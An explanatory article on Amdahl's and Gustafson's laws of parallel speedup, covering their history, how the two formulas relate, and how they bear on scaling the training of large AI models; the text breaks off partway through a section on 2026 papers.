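# Gustafson's Law and Amdahl's Law, and Their Use in Debates about AI Scaling

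## Amdahl's argument of 1967 and Gustafson's reply of 1988

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are two formulas for how much faster a job runs on many processors than on one. Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer architect at IBM, argued that part of any real job has to be done in sequence, and that this part limits the speedup however many processors the machine has. John Gustafson (1988), who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, replied in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that people with bigger machines usually run bigger jobs, and that the speedup on those jobs can keep rising.

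Both laws began as arguments about supercomputers. They now also bear on debates about AI scaling: how much adding chips can shorten a model's training, whether a team of AI agents gets more done than one agent, and how fast AI research could go if AI systems did most of it. Writers on these questions often name Amdahl but rarely Gustafson, though some make Gustafson's point without naming him.

### Serial work, parallel work and speedup

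A processor, the component of a computer that carries out instructions, works through a program step by step. Several processors can work on different pieces of a program at the same time, but only if the pieces do not depend on each other. Often they do. For example, a computer cannot add two numbers before it has worked out both of them. A job therefore has a serial part, which must happen in sequence, and a parallel part, which processors can divide among themselves. In a weather simulation, loading the program and reading in the starting conditions are mostly serial. Updating the air pressure at a million points on a map is mostly parallel, since each processor can take its own patch.

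Speedup is the time a job takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on N processors. If a job takes 100 minutes on one processor and 10 minutes on 20, the speedup is 10. The maximum speedup on 20 processors is ordinarily 20.

### Amdahl's case for the single processor

In April 1967 Amdahl argued for the single fast processor at a computer conference in Atlantic City. His opponent was Daniel Slotnick, whose ILLIAC IV was to have 256 processors, all executing one stream of instructions.

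Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were for "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. On a machine dedicated to one purpose, programmers might halve it, but he thought it highly improbable that they could cut it to a third. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate. Halving the 40% leaves a job 20% serial, which can run at most five times faster. Cutting it to a third leaves about 13%, which allows a speedup of 7.5 times.

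That bound was optimistic because real physical problems have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and different effects spread through them at different rates. Amdahl estimated that these complications would reduce a parallel machine's performance by another half to one order of magnitude, compared with a version of the same problem without them. He also argued from cost. On the price data of the day, doubling the hardware in a single computer could be expected to quadruple its performance, while two processors with a shared memory needed about 2.2 times the hardware and delivered about 1.8 times the performance. He wrote that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

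The paper has no equations and only one figure, as the editors who reprinted it in 2007 remarked. The formula for Amdahl's law seems to have been in the talk instead. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), Amdahl showed it on his overhead slides as standard engineering algebra, and Willis Ware put it into a RAND report three years later under the name "Amdahl's law". Late in life, in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2013), Amdahl set out the formula as he had originally presented it.

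### The formula and its ceiling

Take a job of fixed size and set its running time on one processor to 1. Call the serial share of that time s and the parallel share p, so that s + p = 1. Now give the job N processors. Extra processors do nothing for the serial part, which still takes s. If they split the parallel part evenly, it takes p/N. The whole job then takes s + p/N, and dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

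speedup = 1/(s + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero while s stays the same. The running time therefore cannot fall below s, and the speedup cannot exceed 1/s. With a serial share of 10%, the speedup cannot exceed 10, even with a million processors.

Amdahl's estimates fit this formula well. HPCwire reports that he expected the operating system of a machine like the ILLIAC IV to take 25 to 45% of the processor cycles, and that he predicted a two-fold to four-fold speedup from 64 processors. With s set to 0.25 and 0.45, the formula gives speedups of 3.8 and 2.2.

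The speedup falls quickly as the serial share, s, rises above zero, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build a very large machine. On 1,024 processors, a serial share of half a percent cuts the speedup to 167, one percent cuts it to 91, and four percent cuts it to 24.

The formula overestimates speedup because it leaves out the work of synchronising processors and passing messages between them. Los Alamos Science's *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (1983), which credits the same model to Ware, adds a term for this work to the running time. This overhead usually grows with the number of processors. With the added term, the speedup reaches a maximum at some number of processors, and using more than that makes the job slower.

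### Karp's hundred dollars

Denning (1988) recounts in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that old doubts about parallel computing resurfaced in 1984, when companies announced the first commercial machines with hundreds or thousands of processors. Sceptics asked why anyone should buy a thousand processors if having to run even 1% of a program serially limits the speedup to 100. Denning adds that specialists in parallel computing did not regard the doubts of 1967 as binding two decades later. According to HPCwire, Amdahl himself was chagrined that people took him for an enemy of parallel computing. He said he had never meant the argument for machines whose processors each have their own memory and follow their own instructions.

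Alan Karp, a scientist at IBM, was among the doubters. At a 1985 conference in Norfolk, Virginia, he heard talk of machines with 1,000, 4,000 and even a million processors, but nobody had shown him a good speedup on a much smaller one. He offered $100 to the first person to demonstrate a speedup of at least 200 on a general-purpose parallel computer doing scientific work. The offer circulated by e-mail in December 1985, appeared in print in early 1986, and was to run for ten years. In terms of Amdahl's law, Karp was betting that practical programs are at least 0.5% serial, since that fraction limits speedup to 1/0.005, or 200. Bell, Bailey and colleagues (2017) recall in *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize*, a retrospective that Karp co-wrote, that he told a reporter he had offered only $100 "because somebody might" win it.

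Under the rules preserved in Netlib's *Karp Challenge*, an entrant needed three different programs, each a complete application with its input and output included. Karp excluded problems that split into independent pieces with no effort. The same problem had to run on one processor and on many, and the entrant could not limit the single processor's memory to make it look slow.

That last rule was awkward for many parallel machines, because each processor has only a small memory of its own, and a problem that fits on one processor is tiny for the whole machine. John Rice and C. Bajaj of Purdue University raised the matter within days. A 1,000-processor machine from NCUBE had 128 megabytes of memory in total, and a conventional Cray supercomputer had 8 million words. They asked which machine the comparison was unfair to, if it was unfair at all.

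Gordon Bell, then at the US National Science Foundation, liked the challenge but did not expect anyone to win it. He added a $1,000 prize, with his own money, for the best speedup of the year.

### The Sandia experiments

Robert Benner, John Gustafson and Gary Montry of Sandia won both. They used an NCUBE with 1,024 processors, each with half a megabyte of memory and its own instructions. Amdahl later said he had not had this kind of machine in mind. Their three programs calculated how a beam fixed at one end bends under a load, followed a surface wave as it struck a barrier, and simulated an unstable flow of gas. Dongarra, Karp and Kennedy, who were judges, write in *The Gordon Bell Awards for 1987* that they had expected the winning speedup to be 50 or less.

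The team ran each program in two ways. In fixed-size scaling, also called strong scaling, they took the largest problem that fits on one processor and spread it over increasing numbers of processors. In scaled-size scaling, or weak scaling, they gave every processor a full load, so the problem grew with the number of processors. Gustafson's two-page note gives only the scaled speedups. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, the longer paper by Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), gives both sets, with two of the scaled figures slightly lower than in the note.

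| Program, on 1,024 processors | Fixed-size speedup | Scaled speedup (longer paper) | Scaled speedup (Gustafson's note) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam stress | 502 | 1,019 | 1,021 |
| Surface waves | 637 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Unstable fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 | 1,016 |

The fixed-size runs won the prizes. (The judges' report gives a speedup of 452 for the beam problem, somewhat below the published figure.) Amdahl's law applies directly to these runs, and their speedups are consistent with it. Gustafson and colleagues calculated from the speedups that the serial share s was between 0.0006 and 0.001. This figure includes every effect that kept the machine from its ideal speed. Karp had in effect bet that s would be 0.005 or more. The team had shown that careful programmers could make s much smaller than the sceptics assumed, though some newspapers suggested that Sandia had disproved a basic law of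 computing.

The wave program took 12,780 seconds, about three and a half hours, to run a grid of 192 by 192 points on one processor. On 1,024 processors, each handling a patch of 6 by 6 points, the same grid took 20 seconds. With perfect speedup, it would have taken 12.5 seconds. Of the extra 7.5 seconds, 4.2 came from the inefficiency of the very short loops each processor now ran, and 2.6 came from messages between processors. Loading and output took the rest.

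For the scaled run, the team gave each processor its own patch of 192 by 192 points, which made a grid of 6,144 by 6,144. The run took 12,824 seconds, almost exactly as long as the small problem took on one processor, and covered 1,024 times as many points.

No single processor could hold that large grid, so the team had to estimate the one-processor running time on which the scaled speedup depends. They measured how much of each processor's time went on waiting and communicating, which was less than half a percent, and counted the rest as useful work, equivalent to that of 1,020 processors. They estimated that one processor with enough memory would have needed about five months for the waves, 3.6 years for the fluid and some 20 years for the beam. The estimate looks sound. The rate of arithmetic, measured separately, gives the same 1,020 for the waves, and the judges took the nearly constant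 running times as a sign that the beam figure was reasonably accurate too.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other programs. All three Sandia programs solve equations over a region of space. Most of the communication is between neighbouring patches, and the programmer can divide the work evenly in advance. Denning gives a counterexample from image processing. At first, all the processors are busy looking for outlines in separate pieces of a picture. Then they join the outlines across pieces, and any processor whose piece contains little has nothing to do.

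### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson objected to Amdahl's assumption that the job stays the same size when the machine grows, not to his algebra. He thought this assumption almost never holds outside academic research. Users choose the grid resolution and the number of time steps, and they tend to choose whatever fills the time they are willing to wait. Wolfe (2015), in *Compilers and More*, gives the example of the daily weather forecast, which has to be ready within two to four hours. Forecasters use a faster computer to make the forecast more precise, not to get the same forecast earlier.

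The alternative formula, which Gustafson credits to his Sandia colleague E. Barsis, assumes that the running time stays constant as processors are added and that only the parallel part of the job grows with their number. The second assumption is an approximation, but it closely matched the results at Sandia. Program loading and startup took about as long for large problems as for small ones, while the parallel work in the three programs grew by a factor of 1,023.99 or slightly more on 1,024 processors.

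This time, set the running time on the parallel machine to 1. Call the serial share of that time s′ and the parallel share p′, so that s′ + p′ = 1. Then ask how long one processor would need for the same job. It would do the serial part in s′, as before. During p′ all N processors were at work, and a single processor would have to do their N portions one after another, which takes p′N. Its total is s′ + p′N, and since the parallel machine took 1, that total is also the speedup:

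scaled speedup = s′ + p′N

Each extra processor adds p′ to the speedup, which therefore has no ceiling. For Sandia's wave run, with an s′ of 0.0034, the formula gives a speedup of about 1,020 on 1,024 processors. Gustafson wanted the profession to measure speedup this way, and blamed its "mental block" about large parallel machines on a misuse of Amdahl's formula.

The two figures can differ widely, as they do for a job with 10% serial work run on 100 processors. Suppose the job takes ten hours on one processor, one hour of it serial and nine parallel. On 100 processors, the serial hour remains and the nine parallel hours shrink to 5.4 minutes, so the job takes 65.4 minutes. The speedup under Amdahl's law is therefore 9.2.

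For Gustafson's law, suppose instead that the 100 processors run for ten hours on a larger job, again with one serial hour and nine hours in which all of them work. One processor would need 1 + 9 × 100 = 901 hours, so the scaled speedup is 901 / 10 = 90.1. With 1,000 processors, Amdahl's figure rises only to 9.9, while Gustafson's rises to 900.1.

In the second case, the 10% is a share of the time on the parallel machine, not of the time on one processor. The serial hour is only about 0.1% of the 901 hours the larger job would take on one processor, and with that value Amdahl's law also gives a speedup of 90.1. That speedup is relative to a hypothetical one-processor run of the larger job. Someone who only wants the original ten-hour job done still has to wait 65.4 minutes on 100 processors, a speedup of only 9.2.

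## Why the two laws agree, and when each applies

### One law, two serial shares

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are two ways of writing the same law. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, Shi (1996) blamed nearly thirty years of argument on confusing s, the serial share of the running time on one processor, with s′, the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. For the same job, s′ is larger than s because extra processors shorten everything except the serial part.

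Shi's example is a job that takes ten seconds on ten processors, with six of those seconds spent on serial work. One processor would take 6 seconds for the serial part and 4 × 10 = 40 for the parallel part, or 46 in total, so the speedup is 4.6. The serial share of the ten-processor time, s′, is 60%, while the serial share of the one-processor time, s, is 6/46, or about 13%. Amdahl's formula gives 4.6 with s but only 1.6 with s′, so anyone who uses s′ in place of s will think they have found an exception to Amdahl's law.

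The conversion follows from Gustafson's own reasoning. A job that takes 1 on the parallel machine would take s′ + p′N on one processor, and s′ of that is serial, so

s = s′/(s′ + p′N)

In the earlier example, this turns the 10% into 0.1/90.1, or 0.11%, which is why Amdahl's law also gave 90.1 there. The conversion also works in reverse. The fixed ten-hour job took 65.4 minutes on 100 processors, and 60 of those minutes were serial, so s′ is 91.7%. Gustafson's formula then gives a speedup of 0.917 + 0.0826 × 100 = 9.2, the same as Amdahl's.

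Karbowski (2008), in *Amdahl's and Gustafson-Barsis laws revisited*, derived one formula from the other in a few lines. The derivation uses the fact that the serial part of a given job takes the same time on any number of processors. If the job takes time T₁ on one processor and T on N, the serial part takes s′T in both cases, and the parallel part would take T₁ − s′T on one processor, so T = s′T + (T₁ − s′T)/N. Solving for the speedup, T₁/T, gives s′ + p′N.

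Amdahl's law has a ceiling and Gustafson's does not because Amdahl's curve holds s constant as processors are added, while Gustafson's line holds s′ constant. s′ can stay constant only if the job grows. In the fixed ten-hour job, it rises from 91.7% on 100 processors to 99.1% on 1,000, and the speedup barely changes. Shi therefore warned against reading the effect of extra processors directly from Gustafson's formula, and recommended working with times instead of percentages. Juurlink and Meenderinck (2012), in *Amdahl's law for predicting the future of multicores considered harmful*, make a similar complaint about graphs that show both laws together. On 100 processors, a parallel share of 50% in Gustafson's formula corresponds to 99% in Amdahl's.

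Both formulas also assume that the one-processor program and the parallel program do the same total work. Shi's counterexample is a simple sorting method whose work grows with the square of the length of the list. If ten processors each sort a tenth of the list, each does a hundredth of the original work, so they can finish more than ten times sooner, even after merging the pieces. But a single processor could also sort the ten pieces in turn. The extra speedup comes from using a better method, so it disappears when the parallel program is compared with the best one-processor program.

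### The percentages in Gustafson's paper

Gustafson's 1988 note contains the confusion that Shi described. Gustafson defines s as the serial time on one processor and then gives "s = 0.4 – 0.8 percent" for the three Sandia programs. If those figures were s as he defined it, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup on 1,024 processors to between about 110 and 200. Gustafson reports speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 and asks how this can be when Amdahl's argument would predict otherwise.

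If the figures are s′, the puzzle is resolved, because Gustafson's formula then gives speedups of 1,016 to 1,020, which roughly match those reported (the reported speedup of 1,021 would need an s′ of about 0.3%). Shi converted the figures to an s of 0.0004 to 0.0008% and got the same speedups from Amdahl's formula.

Shi was right about the note, but Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia had already done this conversion. Their longer paper, also from 1988, gives the wave program an s′ of 0.34% and an s of about 0.0003%, or 44 seconds of overhead in 13.1 million seconds of work. They also wrote that s tends to shrink as the problem grows with the machine. Amdahl's law held in every run, but s was much smaller in the scaled runs.

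### How fast the parallel work grows

In 1990 Sun and Ni published a formula that covers Amdahl's fixed job, Gustafson's growing job and other cases too. Sun and Chen (2010), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's law in the multicore era*, give it in a simplified form. Let s and p be the shares of the original job on one processor, and let G be the factor by which the parallel work grows. Then

speedup = (s + pG)/(s + pG/N)

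The numerator is the time one processor would need for the larger job, and the denominator is the time N processors need. With G = 1, this is Amdahl's law. With G = N, the denominator is s + p = 1, so the formula becomes s + pN. The larger job then takes as long on N processors as the original took on one. This means s and p are also the shares of the running time on the parallel machine, which makes the formula Gustafson's law.

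G can also be larger than N. Sun and Ni considered users who make the job as large as memory allows, on a machine where each processor has its own memory. Multiplying two matrices of n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations but only enough memory for 3n² numbers. With 100 processors, the machine has 100 times the memory, so n can be ten times larger, which makes the work 1,000 times larger. If the original job was 10% serial and the serial part stays the same, the speedup is 98.9, compared with 90.1 under Gustafson's law. The speedup is higher because the parallel work grows 1,000 times instead of 100 times, but the job now takes 9.1 times as long as the original did on one processor.

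The Sandia experiments had the same difficulty, though the nearly constant running times hide it. Gustafson and colleagues kept the number of time steps the same for every grid size, but on a finer grid each step must cover less physical time. The scaled wave grid was 32 times finer in each direction, so following the wave for as long as the small run did would have taken 32 times as many steps, or nearly five days instead of three and a half hours. The largest beam problem would have taken more than a week to solve. A user who wanted to follow the wave for the same physical time within the original three and a half hours could have used a grid only about ten times finer. Gustafson's law still applies to that user, but the larger job is much less impressive than the one Sandia ran.

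### How fast the serial work grows

Sun and Ni's formula keeps Gustafson's assumption that the serial work stays constant. Schryen (2022), in *Speedup and efficiency of computational parallelization*, drops it and lets the serial work grow by its own factor, F:

speedup = (sF + pG)/(sF + pG/N)

The ten-hour job from earlier has one hour of serial work and nine hours of parallel work on one processor. Suppose it now runs on 100 processors, with 100 times as much parallel work.

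| Serial work | Time on one processor | Time on 100 processors | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 hour | 901 hours | 10 hours | 90.1 |
| Grows tenfold | 910 hours | 19 hours | 47.9 |
| Grows a hundredfold | 1,000 hours | 109 hours | 9.2 |

In the bottom row, the job has grown a hundredfold, but the speedup is still the one Amdahl's law gives for the original job. Making a job bigger doesn't improve the speedup if the serial part grows just as fast. Schryen shows that as N goes to infinity, the speedup has a ceiling if the serial and parallel work grow at the same rate. If the serial work grows faster, the speedup falls towards 1, and the extra processors are close to useless. If the parallel work grows faster, there is no ceiling, but the speedup may fall further behind the number of processors. In the middle row, the parallel work grows in step with N and the serial work with its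 square root. With the same growth rates, the speedup on 10,000 processors is 827, which is higher than in that row but only 8% of the ideal, down from 48%.

For a given number of processors, the speedup depends only on the ratio of G to F. Juurlink and Meenderinck also get 47.9 for 100 processors by keeping the serial work constant and increasing the parallel work only tenfold. They think Gustafson's assumption is too optimistic for many programs. Video processing can use more processors at higher resolutions, but resolutions will not rise forever. Matrix multiplication also gives 47.9 if reading in the matrices is the serial part. Making n ten times larger requires 100 times as much reading and 1,000 times as much arithmetic, so the speedup is 47.9 instead of the 98.9 it would be if the amount of reading stayed constant.

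Programmers have some control over how the serial part grows. At Sandia, each processor that had a copy of the program passed it on to others, so the number of copies doubled at every step. If the host computer had loaded the processors one at a time, the loading time would have grown in proportion to their number. Passing copies along cut the loading time of one program on 512 processors from 61 seconds to 1.3. Filling the memory of all 1,024 processors took less than a minute, instead of an hour and twenty minutes. The serial work at Sandia stayed nearly constant partly because the team worked to keep it so.

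Which law to apply therefore depends on whether people want a bigger job done or only the same job done sooner, and, if they want a bigger one, on how its serial part grows. Neither formula contains this information. If the job stays the same, Amdahl's law with the original s gives the maximum speedup from extra processors. If the job grows and its serial part hardly does, Gustafson's law is a good guide. If the serial part grows as fast as the rest, Amdahl's limit on speedup applies again, however large the job.

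### When more processors make things slower

Neither law includes the coordination overhead that Los Alamos Science added to Amdahl's formula in 1983. Neil Gunther, a performance analyst, had been using another formula for it since 1993, the universal scalability law. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, writes it as

speedup = N/(1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

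Here σ is the serial share, Amdahl's s, and κ measures the overhead of keeping processors consistent with one another. When κ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. The κ term grows with N(N − 1) because each of the N processors may have to exchange data with the N − 1 others. The speedup peaks when N is √((1 − σ)/κ) and falls after that.

Even a tiny κ matters on a large machine. With σ at 10% and κ at 0.0001, speedup peaks at 8.4 on about 95 processors. On 1,000 processors it falls to 5.0, while Amdahl's law would give 9.9. Gunther's examples of programs with both costs are reservation systems and databases in which many users update the same records. Searching text in parallel has neither cost. Gunther compares the coordination term to Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

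A bigger job raises the speedup here too, but only up to a limit. Suppose the parallel work grows in proportion to N, while coordination takes as many seconds as it did for the small job. With the same σ and κ, the speedup on 1,000 processors is 818 instead of 5.0. But coordination time still grows with N, which keeps the speedup below 9,000 on any number of processors. If a bigger job also needs more coordination, the limit is lower.

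Gunther's analysis also makes Amdahl's law look less severe. It treats the processors as customers that compute for a while and then need a shared resource, which serves one of them at a time. Amdahl's formula describes the worst case, in which all the processors request the resource at the same moment and have to queue. If their requests come at different times, some can keep computing while another is served.

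### The dispute over multicore chips

The 1988 argument resumed twenty years later, over the design of ordinary computer chips. The speed of single processors had stopped doubling every 18 months, and manufacturers were putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. In *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty (2017) estimated that the cores of the day were about 20 times slower than they would have been if the doubling had continued after 2003. In 2008, Hill and Marty had used Amdahl's law to compare chips with many small cores to chips with a few large, fast ones.

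Hill and Marty assumed that a core with four times the area runs twice as fast. Under that assumption, the best design for a chip with room for 16 small cores is eight cores of twice the size if the program is 90% parallel, and a single large core if it is only half parallel. They concluded that researchers should look for ways to make individual cores faster, even if that takes a lot of chip area.

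Sun and Chen accepted this analysis but said it holds only if users do not ask for more when they get more computing power. Citing Gustafson, they calculated that a 90% parallel program on 1,024 cores would have a speedup of 922 under his assumption, compared with about 10 under Amdahl's. Juurlink and Meenderinck then compared the chip designs again under Gustafson's law and found that 16 small cores beat every alternative for any program that is at least half parallel. They also tried a compromise in which the parallel work grows with the square root of the chip's capacity. Under that assumption, larger cores sped up the half-parallel program by only 25%, whereas under Amdahl's law they more than doubled its speed.

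According to Juurlink and Meenderinck, Hill and Marty mentioned Gustafson's law briefly and replied that chips should also work well under Amdahl's more pessimistic assumptions. That seems a fair reply from a chip designer, who cannot choose what customers will run. Juurlink and Meenderinck agree that faster cores are worth pursuing, but for a different reason. They expect plenty of old software that can use only one core to remain in service for decades.

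Sun and Chen thought the real obstacle was memory. Fetching a number from memory took about 0.3 processor cycles in 1980 and 220 in 2005, so cores spend much of their time waiting for data. Their model replaces the serial part with this delay. The speedup can keep growing if the delay stays constant as cores are added and the job grows. They conceded that the delay did not stay constant for most applications, but called this a technical problem rather than an inherent limit.

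## Training large AI models on many processors

### One training step on many chips

A language model contains billions of parameters, numbers that determine how it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts them in many small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the tokens that follow. They then compute the gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. Finally, they update the parameters and start on the next batch.

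A training batch is easy to divide among chips. In data parallelism, the usual arrangement, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. If 100 chips each hold a copy, a batch of 1,000 documents is split into ten per chip. The chips then average their gradients, and every copy makes the same update. The next step cannot start until this update is finished, because its gradient depends on the updated parameters, so the steps must run serially.

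Some of the work within each training step must also be done in order. Each layer of the model uses the output of the layer before it, and the gradient calculation then goes back through the layers in reverse. Engineers can split one layer's arithmetic among several chips, or give each chip different layers and have the chips process different pieces of the batch at the same time. But each piece of text still has to pass through the layers in sequence.

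### Bigger clusters, bigger models

Developers who get a bigger cluster usually train a larger model on more text rather than train the same model faster, much as Gustafson's users chose a finer grid. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that training compute (the total arithmetic in a run) was growing about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

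Developers can easily adjust the size of a training job. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. With 100 times the compute, a developer can therefore train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. Training runs have also become longer, whereas Gustafson's formula assumes a constant running time. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs.

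The batch can also grow with the cluster, so that each worker keeps the same number of examples. *Tula* (2026), a paper on large-batch training, calls this weak scaling. Each step then processes more text in about the same time as before, apart from the extra communication.

Training differs from Gustafson's case in how much the extra work achieves. At Sandia, every extra grid point contributed to the result, but a batch 1,000 times larger does not bring 1,000 times the progress. Larger training runs also usually need more sequential steps, whereas Sandia's serial work stayed nearly constant.

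### The critical batch size

The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the text, so a larger batch makes each step more useful. Once the estimate is nearly exact, more examples hardly change it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula for the cost of reaching a given loss. Let S be the number of steps and E the number of examples that a run uses, and let S_min and E_min be the fewest possible of each. Then

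(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

Multiplying this out gives SE = S × E_min + E × S_min. A run with B examples in each batch uses E = BS examples in total, so dividing both sides by E gives

S = S_min + E_min/B

For a fixed target, this relation has the form of Amdahl's law. S_min is the serial part, which no batch size can shorten. The batch size B divides E_min, the parallel part, just as the number of processors divides p in Amdahl's law. McCandlish and colleagues derived the relation from the statistics of noisy gradients, not from Amdahl's law. They defined the critical batch size as E_min/S_min. At that size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

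As an illustration, suppose that S_min is 50,000 and the critical batch size is 4 million tokens, which makes E_min 200 billion tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Speedup over the smallest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 250,000 | 250 billion | 1 |
| 4 million | 100,000 | 400 billion | 2.5 |
| 40 million | 55,000 | 2.2 trillion | 4.5 |
| 400 million | 50,500 | 20.2 trillion | 4.95 |

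The speedups assume that the number of chips grows with the batch, so that every step takes equally long. They match Amdahl's law for a serial share of 20%, which limits the speedup to 5. Going from 4 million to 40 million tokens takes ten times as many chips but shortens the run by only 45%. The extra chips stay busy, whereas in Amdahl's account they would sit idle, but they work on examples that barely improve the update. A cluster can therefore look fully occupied while most of its work is wasted.

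McCandlish and colleagues tested their model on eight tasks, where the largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples in image recognition to millions in the video game Dota 2. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the formula fits language models decently except at very small batch sizes. Its known flaw there is that it implies a batch of one example makes the best use of data, when in practice the loss gets worse below a certain batch size.

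Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, gives larger batches an extra advantage, because generating twice as many attempts can take less than twice as long. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, with one common method, larger batches cut the time to reach a target by up to 29%, a speedup of 1.4.

### How many steps larger runs need

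The critical batch size appears to grow more slowly than the amount of training text. If it grew as fast, developers could train on more text without taking more steps, and Gustafson's assumption of constant serial work would hold. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. With the amount of text held constant, a model ten times larger had a critical batch size only about 20% larger. With more text, the critical batch size rose roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues set the threshold at 20% extra data, while McCandlish and colleagues allow 100%, so the 2024 paper's critical batch sizes are smaller. Bergsma and colleagues used the 100% threshold and a different training setup, and also found roughly square-root growth.

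The number of steps should therefore also grow as the square root of the amount of text. With 100 times the text, the critical batch is ten times larger, and the run needs ten times as many steps. If the extra compute is split equally between parameters and text, 100 times the compute means ten times the text and about 3.2 times the steps. These figures are inferred from small models rather than measured on the largest runs.

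The newest fits leave considerable uncertainty about that figure. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) estimated that the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of text, grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.57. The number of training steps would then grow as the power 0.43, or about sevenfold for 100 times the text. The other fits that Schaipp lists imply 4 to 17 times as many steps.

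*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result for anyone counting on larger batches. Merrill and colleagues took copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model saved at various points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. That size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. If it stays level, the number of further steps grows in proportion to the number of further tokens, and the square-root rule is too optimistic for long runs. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is consistent with that rule.

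Their result also suggests that training can take fewer steps if it starts with small batches and enlarges them as the critical size rises. When they trained the smaller model this way, it took 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss.

### What fits into three months

Extra training steps matter most when a run has a deadline. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated the largest run that could finish in three months. They cite Amdahl's law and treat the training steps and the model's layers as the serial part.

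Erdil and Schneider-Joseph start with a delay of about 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, which includes starting the operation on a chip and communicating with other chips. A model with 100 layer blocks needs two multiplications per block in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each training step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows at most about 2.2 billion steps in three months. With 4 million tokens per batch and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about 2×10³¹ operations, a limit they call the latency wall.

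Well before that, chips would spend too much of their time moving data. As a cluster grows, each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication, and its arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it has to fetch and send. On the H100 chips of the time, efficiency would start to drop noticeably for training runs of about 2×10²⁸ operations. Beyond that point, adding chips would still help, but each would add less. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the work, Epoch AI expected developers to reach such limits in about three years.

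The lower limit matters more in practice. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars, so cost would probably limit training before latency did. A run of 2×10²⁸ operations would cost more than $20 billion, a large but plausible sum.

Both limits depend heavily on how fast batch sizes grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch grows as the sixth root of compute. A more optimistic rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, close to a cube root, raises the lower limit from 2×10²⁸ to 3×10³³. The square-root rule for text implies roughly a fourth root of compute, between the two assumptions. The 2024 figure may therefore be too low, but the range is too wide for a confident forecast.

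Models also tend to get deeper as they grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a model with ten times the parameters has about 1.9 times the layers. With 3.2 times the training steps as well, 100 times the compute makes the chain of serial operations about six times longer. That growth is slow enough for the speedup to have no ceiling, as in the earlier cases of slow serial growth. But Gustafson's argument also assumes a constant running time, and a chain that keeps lengthening will eventually take longer than any fixed time. Shallower models, shorter delays or longer runs would all allow more scaling before that happens. Doubling the duration quadruples the size of run at which latency becomes prohibitive.

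A shortage of new text makes the deadline harder to meet. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that models trained many times on the same text do best with unusually small batches. The noise in small batches probably helps keep a model from fitting the quirks of its training text. Min estimated by extrapolation that near-optimal training of a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 214 passes over the text and 340 million steps. That would occupy only 6,144 H100 chips, but for 22.6 years. Min calls this an extreme extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.

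The experiments show that adding chips can make the trained model worse. With time for 8,000 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss with a large batch on 64 chips. Given four times as long, it did better with a small batch on 16 chips. Amdahl's law never predicts an advantage for the smaller cluster, but here the larger batch changes what the model learns as well as how fast it learns.

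### Two papers that cite Gustafson

Two 2026 papers cite Gustafson and apply his idea to AI. In *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, Lu (2026) rewrites Gustafson's law in Amdahl's form, much as Shi did, and then considers how a designer should divide a chip between programmable circuits and specialised ones, which do one kind of task very efficiently.

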